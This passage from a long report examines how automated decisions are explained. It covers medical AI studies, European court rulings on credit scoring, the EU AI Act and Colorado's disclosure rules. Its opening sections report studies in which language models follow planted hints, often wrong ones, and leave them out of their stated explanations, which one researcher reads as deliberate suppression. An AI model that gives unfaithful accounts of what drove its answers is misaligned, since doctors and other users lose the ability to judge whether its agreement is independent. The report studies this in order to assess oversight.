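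Newer models have since replaced both of these. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights, using 498 general and scientific questions. When a hint swayed their answers, the models admitted it between 40% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 90% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the method used to judge whether reasoning admits a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

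Many of these models write long working notes before a shorter final answer. Young's most important result for hospitals is that a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A more ordinary explanation is that the final answer is a summary and so leaves things out. Whatever the cause, the omission matters because a busy doctor will probably read only the final answer.

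Afolabi and colleagues ran a blunt version of the test by adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." to their medical questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Without hints, the three models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. These rates aren't directly comparable with Young's because they cover every explanation, not just those where the model changed its answer.

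Models don't follow every irrelevant cue. In another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, the correct answer to every worked example was option B, but the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the test questions.

A doctor may well type "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" If the model agrees because of that sentence but explains its answer by the fever and the X-ray, the doctor will think she has a second opinion when she mostly has her own opinion back. This can happen even if the model isn't malfunctioning, since following what a user says isn't necessarily a fault. She can avoid the problem by leaving her guess out of the question, but an earlier doctor's guess is harder to keep out because it is often part of the record.

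*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint may lead a model to consider an option it had neglected, and the medical argument it then writes may be how it actually reaches the answer. The paper also warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, so checking for mentions can mislead in both directions. The objection limits what a low score proves about the written steps, but a doctor who typed in her guess still needs to know that the model's agreement wasn't independent, even if every step of its argument is genuine.

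### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps in a randomized experiment published in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

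Each clinician first judged two cases without help, then three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI raised or lowered that figure.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
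|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it, and the heat maps reduced that harm by only an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

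Other studies of heat maps found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

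*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a better result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with them. With the heat maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once by then, which alone could explain the faster reading and some of the extra accuracy.

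Explanations in words seem to have more effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without an LLM. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without an LLM and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw mainly the diagnosis.

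Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists using the reasoning to judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Their own figures for how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis only partly support this.

| Form of advice | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
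| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a ranked list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. But when the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning were misled as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong than when it was right. This suggests they weren't checking the explanations closely, since a wrong one should have made them hesitate.

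Some of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this restriction also removed the cases where advice made the most difference, and that the advantage persisted in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. The step-by-step group had only four wrong diagnoses, too few to determine whether the reasoning helped beyond making the advice more accurate.

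GPT-4 working alone also beat every group of radiologists, so trusting it was a good strategy in this experiment. An explanation that merely made the advice more persuasive would have raised accuracy too. Such an explanation would do harm if the model were wrong more often, or biased like the one in the heat-map experiment. Spitzer and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's reasoning was faithful.

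### Testing the software or explaining each case

Such results support people who would rather put the effort into testing the software. Afolabi and colleagues cite a warning from Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) that a list of influential features can make a model that depends on shortcuts appear to reason like a human. If explanations can mislead in this way, a hospital has good reason to judge software by its record. It can run the software on several thousand past patients whose diagnoses it knows and count the errors, both overall and separately for older patients, for women and for each type of scanner.

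A test like this is well suited to finding systematic bias. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, each clinician saw the biased model's predictions for only three patients, which is too few to notice a pattern. The hospital would see the pattern repeated hundreds of times and wouldn't need heat maps to find it.

But testing only shows how accurate software is on average. If it is right for 95% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether it is right for the patient in front of her. The software that received a potassium level of 6.1 instead of 4.1 would recommend the wrong treatment even if it had passed every test. A patient who wants to challenge a decision, such as an insurer's refusal of cover, also needs to know what happened in her own case.

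Consent is a weaker argument for explaining the software. A patient deciding about an operation needs to know her diagnosis, the likely benefit and the risks. Her doctor can usually explain these from the examination and published research, even if nobody can explain how the software works. If the software's output is the only reason for the recommendation, the doctor should tell her that and how often the software is right, instead of supplying a medical reason afterwards.

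So doctors do need some information about each case, but a heat map or a paragraph of prose is a poor way to provide it. The screen could list the values the software used and let the doctor change one and rerun the software. She would see the wrong potassium level, correct it and see the recommendation disappear. With an LLM, she would need to do each run a few times because the output can vary.

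By 2023, regulatory guidance had called for medical AI models to include explanations to protect against their errors, and the University of Michigan's article mentions a call for AI whose logic clinicians can review. How much such a requirement protects patients depends on what counts as an explanation. A developer could claim to meet it by adding a heat map, although heat maps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model. It would be harder to use a merely plausible explanation to meet a requirement that clinicians be shown the inputs, the sources behind the recommendation and the software's error rate for similar patients.

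## The Austrian credit-score case and the European right to an explanation

People refused by an automated decision in any industry can ask for an explanation under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a dispute over a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, decided what that phrase means.

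According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman known as CK wanted to sign or extend a mobile contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her credit too low. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

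D&B had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation.

CK sued to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the score and other information D&B had given her indicated very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

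### A description of the wrong calculation

The CJEU did not decide whether D&B's information was false. It considered the possibility that D&B had shown CK one profile and sent the operator another. In that case, the statement about equal weights might have correctly described the first profile, but it would still be an unfaithful explanation of the refusal, which was based on the second.

The explanation was also implausible, since very good credit is not a reason to refuse someone credit. This probably helped CK, because if D&B had given her a poor score from the wrong calculation, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

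D&B's information was not traceable because CK could not match it to the assessment the operator had used. A copy of that assessment, with its date and the version of the formula, would have let CK check whether they matched.

Even an accurate statement that the factors were weighted equally explains very little. Suppose a company gives an applicant between 0 and 100 points each for age, household size and neighborhood, and averages them. She gets 95, 95 and 5, which average 65, but the operator requires 70. The three factors have equal weight, but her neighborhood is the reason for the refusal, because even with full points for the other two she would average only 68.

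The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether D&B's information was accurate.

### What the CJEU required

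The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the process used in her case. A company can't satisfy this requirement by describing some other calculation or how it usually scores people. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score D&B had disclosed differed from the one behind the refusal, D&B would have to explain the difference.

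The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the person has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason not to explain them. The CFPB took the same position in its withdrawn circular on algorithms.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. In the example, the company could tell the applicant that she would have reached 70 if her neighborhood had earned her at least 20 points. She could understand this without seeing the formula, and an authority could test it by rerunning the calculation. She may not be able to move, but she can check whether the company has her current address. A counterfactual like this can still mislead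 someone who was refused under several separate rules.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU answered this together with the questions about content and did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. It did not adopt the expert's list, and noted only that she can check the accuracy of her personal data under another part of Article 15. So a company must give a faithful explanation but may not have to give the person a way to check it.

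### Why the scoring company has to answer

D&B itself had not refused CK the contract, so it might have argued that the operator owed CK the explanation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had already tried this argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that its clients made the decisions.

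Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

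The ruling also affects whether automated credit scoring is lawful. Article 22 forbids automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The National Law Review reported that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for SCHUFA's scores.

The ruling did not set a threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test. But if an officer at another bank reads each file and approves 40% of the low scorers, the score might not count as a decision. The officer's refusal would not be solely automated either, so a refused applicant might have no right under the GDPR to learn the logic behind her score. A lender could exploit this by adding a reviewer who only confirms what the software recommends. A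 court would then have to decide, as in the UnitedHealth case, whether the reviewer or the software made the decision.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

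In the example of the three factors, the company might show a judge its full table of points. The judge might let the company keep the table secret but require it to tell the applicant that she got 5 points out of 100 for her neighborhood. This would explain to her why she was refused while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

This procedure also partly makes up for the applicant's inability to verify the explanation, because a judge with the real table can compare it with what the company told her. But somebody has to bring a case first, and the judge may need help to understand the model, as the Vienna court did. The applicant also has to trust a comparison she can't see. The Vienna court asked what minimum information she should receive when the rest stays confidential, and the CJEU left this to the case-by-case weighing.

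### What a scoring company would have to keep

A company could hardly explain the procedure it "actually applied" without records of the person's data as they stood on the day it calculated the score, the source of each item, the version of the formula or model, and the score it sent, with the date and recipient. The judgment doesn't list these records, but the GDPR's accountability principle requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the basic rules on handling data, so the company would be responsible for any that were missing.

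For a points table, these records are enough to reconstruct the score. With a machine-learning model, the company would also have to keep the reference group and the settings of the attribution program, since the reasons depend on both. To show how different personal data would have changed the score, it would need a working copy of the old model.

The scoring company may also need information from its client. D&B could calculate how CK's score would have changed, but it would need to know the operator's cutoff to tell her whether she would have got the contract. The CJEU gave "a credit profile" as an example of the result that a company must explain, so a scoring company could argue that it doesn't have to explain the cutoff. The applicant in the example would then learn how to raise her average from 65 to 70, but not that 70 was enough.

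The records also have to last as long as the dispute. In the Austrian case, more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the CJEU's judgment. But the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and people often want their data erased. OQ had asked SCHUFA to delete data she considered wrong, and by the time her case reached the CJEU, SCHUFA reported that it had erased the disputed score. Erasing a score prevents its further use but can also destroy the evidence of why a lender refused someone. A company could instead stop using the score and keep a locked copy until the dispute is over.

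### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It applies when an organization bases a decision about a person on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

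Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help the applicant whose file a loan officer reviewed. The bank would have to explain what the software contributed, the kind of information that patients suing UnitedHealth have spent years trying to get. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. An essay from the research program AlgoSoc therefore argues that the GDPR may leave the article with limited practical effect. This seems right for fully automated refusals, but lending decisions often combine software with human judgment, and the GDPR offers applicants less in those cases.

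The right also depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. The table relies mainly on a law firm's summary, William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, but the entry on public benefits comes from the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

| Use of the system | High-risk? |
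|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit, including by an outside company | Yes |
| Setting the price of a loan and nothing else | No |
| Detecting fraud in lending, if that is the main purpose | No |
| Assessing risk or setting premiums for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Managing insurance claims and nothing else | No |
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits | Yes |

Software that only handles claims is therefore outside Article 86, and so is software for home and car insurance, because the insurance entry covers only life and health. Health insurance is harder to classify than the table suggests. The draft defines risk assessment to include deciding "whether to offer, deny, revoke or deliver services related to health and life insurance". Suppose a program recommends that a health insurer stop paying for a patient's nursing care. The insurer would call this claims management,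 but the patient could reply that the program helps decide whether to deliver or revoke a service. The wording partly supports the patient's reading, but the exclusion of claims management would have little effect if every refusal to pay counted as risk assessment.

The final guidelines might settle this. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. If claims software stays off the high-risk list, the patient can still rely on the GDPR when the refusal is fully automated. Article 22 also bars automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest.

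### The 2026 delay

Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). A week before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems that score credit or assess life and health insurance risks.

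The Omnibus did not change Article 86 or list it among the postponed provisions, which are all in a different chapter. A refused borrower could therefore argue that she has been able to use it since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

Another amendment makes her position worse, because it applies the AI Act to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their designs change significantly from that date on. Any scoring system that a lender uses in 2026 falls into this group, so an attempt to rely on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably fail, although this isn't explicit in the Omnibus. An old model might stay outside the article even after that date if the lender didn't change it. Much would then depend on whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change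 in design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their designs don't change.

The Omnibus amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, so this delay did not affect the right that CK relied on.

In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide the interpretation of Article 86, since both concern a "meaningful" explanation that people can use to defend their rights. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

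These proposals are sensible. BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognize breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. An individual explanation is badly suited to this, because the company may not have noticed a bias in its data or may not want to disclose it.

### Does the GDPR contain a usable right?

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no usable right to an explanation of individual decisions. Its wording gives this view considerable support. The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to give one's point of view and a chance to contest the decision as the minimum safeguards for a person who faces an automated decision, but it does not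 list an explanation. A company could also read "the logic involved" as requiring only a general description of its system, the same for every applicant.

The CJEU rejected this reading. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information due under Article 15 must include those reasons. It used the recital to interpret a binding article, which avoids the objection that a recital can't create a right. It concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their own case. National courts must follow this interpretation, so the 2017 view on whether the right exists no longer describes the law.

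It is still reasonable to doubt whether people can use the European right. In the United States, a lender must give reasons whether a person or a program made the decision. In Europe, a refused borrower has to request an explanation of her case under Article 15, and she may first have to show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender relied strongly on a score. But she can ask for more than an American letter has to contain, because "length of residence" on its own would hardly explain the procedure that led to her score.

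She may also have to wait a long time. CK won a final ruling in 2019 but did not get the explanation. The CJEU's later judgment did not give it to her either, because it only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to apply it.

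## Colorado's rules on explaining automated decisions

In Europe, people who want an automated decision explained have to ask. A Colorado law due to take effect on January 1, 2027 will require companies to write to anyone who loses out in a decision that software materially influenced. The law requires the letter to describe the decision and the software's part in it, but doesn't mention reasons. The state's Department of Law, the attorney general's office, proposed rules that would require the letter to give reasons too.

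### From preventing harm to disclosing decisions

The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, never came into force. It would have required companies to run risk-management programs, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). The new law drops all three duties. With fewer checks required in advance, more depends on whether people can recognize a bad decision from what the company tells them.

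The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it on May 6, requires companies to tell people beforehand that they use automated decision software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

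The bill defines human review fairly strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the software, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. A doctor who approved fifty refusals with one signature would not meet this definition.

For at least three years after a decision, companies must keep the records needed to show that they complied. The bill gives version numbers and change logs as examples, but not the person's data or her score. A company that kept only the records listed could show which model it used but not why the model refused her. Three years may also be too short for a long dispute, since the Austrian phone customer's case lasted more than five.

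### Which decisions the law covers

Software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Under the final rules, which the Department adopted around November 20, 2026, software may meet this test if the person deciding merely reviews its output, or if it filters or narrows the information that person sees, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The law would therefore probably still cover a decision by a loan officer who reads a score before refusing an applicant, whereas in Europe her involvement might exempt it.

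In lending, the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported. The Department's August draft had left both out of its definition, although one of its examples involved a debt sent to collections. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, had asked the Department to exclude them.

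The bill also covers insurance, including decisions on claims, which the draft European guidelines do not class as high-risk. A homeowner whose insurer used software to refuse a storm damage claim could therefore expect a disclosure.

Healthcare is on the list too, but the law generally exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, "except in certain discrete circumstances", according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). These organizations include most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, so the law probably wouldn't help a patient in Gene Lokken's position. A separate Colorado law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions takes effect on the same day, according to the National Law Review.

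The law has a similar gap in public benefits. The bill lists public benefits, but the Department said in October that the law doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A city housing agency could use software to help it refuse a family and owe the family no disclosure under this law. The Department does encourage governments to comply voluntarily.

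The bill also excludes tools that people use only to summarize information or draft text for human review. An LLM that turns a lender's stored attributions into a letter would probably be excluded. The lender would still be responsible for the letter, because its duty to describe the decision doesn't depend on who or what wrote the description.

### What the August draft required

The Colorado Department of Law included the requirement to give reasons in its August 11 proposal, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. It revised the proposal on October 6, after more than sixty comments. The revision changed what the disclosures must contain, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI* (2026), so the August wording may not match the rules the Department adopted in November.

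In August the Department proposed that companies describe the principal reasons accurately and "with specificity". As under the federal Regulation B, citing internal standards or policies would not be enough. Companies would have to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal.

The draft required more disclosure of scores and inferences than Regulation B does. Suppose a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because software rates her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to tell her the score and identify the data behind it, such as her rental history and credit score. If an employer's software guessed an applicant's socioeconomic status from her past jobs and address, the employer would have to disclose the guess as well as the data. That would help her because the guess could be wrong even if the data were correct.

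The draft would have changed very little about the reasons lenders give for refusing loans. A lender that already sends the federal refusal letter would only have had to add information about the software, its data, and the applicant's rights to correction and review. The car-loan letter could still have left out the 45% limit, but the applicant could have found out where the lender got its figures and asked a person to recheck them.

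### Could anyone contest these reasons?

The draft gave sample reasons that the Department considered specific enough. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, suggested a useful standard for judging them in a comment on the rules, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Under this standard, a person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision, investigate what may be wrong and raise an objection that matters. The table applies it to four of the draft's examples.

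| Stated reason | What the person could check | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score and length of employment | Whether the score and her starting date are right | What lowered the score, and how long a job would have been enough |
| Health condition information | Very little without going through her whole file | Which condition counted against her, and which record it came from |
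| Socioeconomic status, inferred from job history and location | Whether the data and the inference are right | How much each item counted |
| Income above the program's $75,000 limit | Her recorded income, against a stated limit | Nothing she needs in order to object |

An applicant who is given "length of employment" as a reason can check whether the lender has it right. If the lender recorded four months instead of fourteen, she can send in her contract. But if the lender correctly recorded fourteen, she can't argue that this should be enough, because she doesn't know what the lender requires. "Credit score" is less useful to her as a reason, since dozens of entries may have affected the score. The draft's separate provision on scores would give her the number and the data behind it, but the draft's example lists a credit score as part of that data without explaining what went into it.

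The Department's wording, "health condition information", is close to useless. Suppose a life insurer refuses a woman whose file lists asthma, an old back operation and a diabetes code that a clinic entered by mistake. If the letter mentioned diabetes, she would see the error at once. With the vaguer phrase, she would probably assume the insurer meant her asthma. She could request her data and find the wrong code, but she would first have to suspect an error. A company might prefer the vague wording to protect her privacy in case someone else opens the letter, but it could put the diagnosis on a secure page instead.

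The income example is the best, because the applicant can compare two numbers. A letter like it would still mislead someone who failed several rules if it named only one. The draft's provision on automatic refusals seems to require the letter to name every such rule, since each would have been enough for a refusal, but it refers to "the automatic-denial factor" in the singular.

One of the model letters slightly misstates the reason for the decision. The software sets a high deposit because the tenant lacks recent rental history, but the letter tells her that her application "did not provide sufficient rental history". A woman who has owned her home for ten years would think she had left something out of the form. She might look for old leases, which wouldn't help because she has no recent rental history.

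Another example shows why giving the real reason is valuable even when it is a bad one. An insurer's software refuses a home insurance claim partly because the claimant's location suggests that she will make more claims in future, which has nothing to do with whether her policy covers the damage. The Department warned that its examples don't imply that such reasons are lawful. A homeowner who was told this reason would have excellent grounds for a complaint, which a plausible letter about wear and tear would have hidden.

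### Companies that can't explain their software

Because specific reasons can still be false, the most important provision in the August draft concerned companies that don't know their real reasons. A company would break the law if it was "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" why the software had influenced the outcome. The CFPB had reached much the same conclusion about lenders in a circular it withdrew in 2025. Colorado proposed to make it a binding rule and extend it beyond credit. *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (National Law Review, 2026) advised employers to understand their tools well enough to comply.

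It is unclear whether the adopted rules include the provision. Neither Barnes & Thornburg nor Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) mentions it in describing those rules, and the Department could have changed or removed it in October or November.

The provision would make a large difference to enforcement. Suppose a landlord buys a program that returns only a score, and writes "insufficient rental history" on every refusal because that is often the problem. Under the August provision, the attorney general could ask the landlord how he knew that was the reason. If he had no answer, he would be in breach even if some of his letters were correct. Without the provision, a general duty of accuracy would still make false letters unlawful, but letters that were correct by luck would comply. The attorney general would have to prove that a particular letter was false, probably by rerunning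 the vendor's model with different inputs.

If the Department dropped the duty to give principal reasons altogether, the landlord could follow the law's own wording and write that an automated system produced a score and an employee reviewed it. This would describe the software's role truthfully but give the tenant nothing to contest. She would then have to rely on human review. The bill at least requires the reviewer to have access to the principal factors behind the software's output.

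A company that buys its software depends on the developer for those factors. The bill requires developers to supply the information reasonably necessary for the disclosures. In the August draft, the Department added that developers' instructions should cover, "as appropriate", how to determine the reasoning and primary factors behind a particular output. This wording is weak, because most other duties in the same rule use "must" and a developer could decide that such instructions weren't appropriate for its product. It also sets no standard for the method, so a developer could tell customers to ask its LLM why it had refused someone, although such self-explanations are unreliable.

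The draft would have let developers withhold trade secrets, but they would still have had to give customers enough information in some other form. The bill excuses a company from disclosing details of the system and its data that the developer never supplied, but not from describing the decision and the software's role. So under the August rules, a landlord couldn't easily have blamed the vendor for a false reason.

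### Objections from both sides

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the October draft mainly over timing, cost and legal authority. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. He also complained that the Department had published no figures on compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups at the October 26 public hearing also raised conflicts with existing laws.

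In response to the request for more time, the Department said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define either kind of violation. If a landlord guesses at reasons because he doesn't understand his software, his violation might not count as intentional. But the law already gives companies some protection. Through 2030, the attorney general must generally notify a company of a violation and give it 60 days to fix it before seeking penalties.

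The Chamber also argued that several provisions went beyond the law. A company could make the same argument against requiring principal reasons in the letter, because the bill never requires them there. The Department could reasonably answer that the bill directs the attorney general to clarify the disclosures so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, which a letter without reasons would hardly provide.

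The August draft would have required companies to name each source of personal data on request, including the original source behind a data broker. SIFMA objected and wanted companies to be able to name only categories of sources where they couldn't trace each one. A tenant who learns only that the data came from "a data broker" doesn't know where to send a correction, though tracing may well be difficult in old systems.

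Other groups thought the rules were too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together urged stronger ones, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers had considered. Such records would have settled much of the argument over UnitedHealth's physicians.

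The adopted rules give neither side everything it wanted. Companies apparently did not get the extra year, and the rules still cover software whose output a person reviews. But the rules set out when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS. An applicant whose request is declined has little to rely on besides the letter, so the letter's accuracy matters more.

### The xAI lawsuit and the limits on enforcement

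The law may take effect before anyone can enforce it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law. The attorney general agreed on April 27 to delay enforcement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and the legislature then replaced the law.

The case is still open. According to Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about December 18, to ask the federal court in Colorado to block the new law. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides that request. xAI may not file one.

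The attorney general still has to issue a formal opinion on the rules and file both documents with the secretary of state. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so they would have to be published by December 12 to be final on January 1.

Even if the court ruled against xAI on January 1, the attorney general would have to wait until January 15 to act. A company would then normally have 60 days, until mid-March, to correct a violation. It could correct a single false letter by sending a new one. If it couldn't explain its model at all, and the August provision survived, it might have to replace the model.

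People who receive false reasons can't sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Applicants will rarely know that a letter is false, so the attorney general would probably have to check letters against the companies' own records without waiting for complaints.

### California's explanation on request

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, also apply from January 1, 2027, but they cover fewer decisions than Colorado's. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), they apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the two states' thresholds vastly different.

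If a loan officer reads a score, studies the file and refuses the applicant, Colorado's law probably applies but California's rules probably don't. The list of significant decisions that Taft, Stettinius & Hollister quotes includes financial services and healthcare but not insurance.

Where California's rules apply, people can often opt out of the automated decision, although a company may refuse if it offers an appeal to a person. People can also ask for a plain-language explanation of the software's purpose, its logic and how the company used its output. This resembles the European right more than Colorado's letter, because people have to ask for the explanation.

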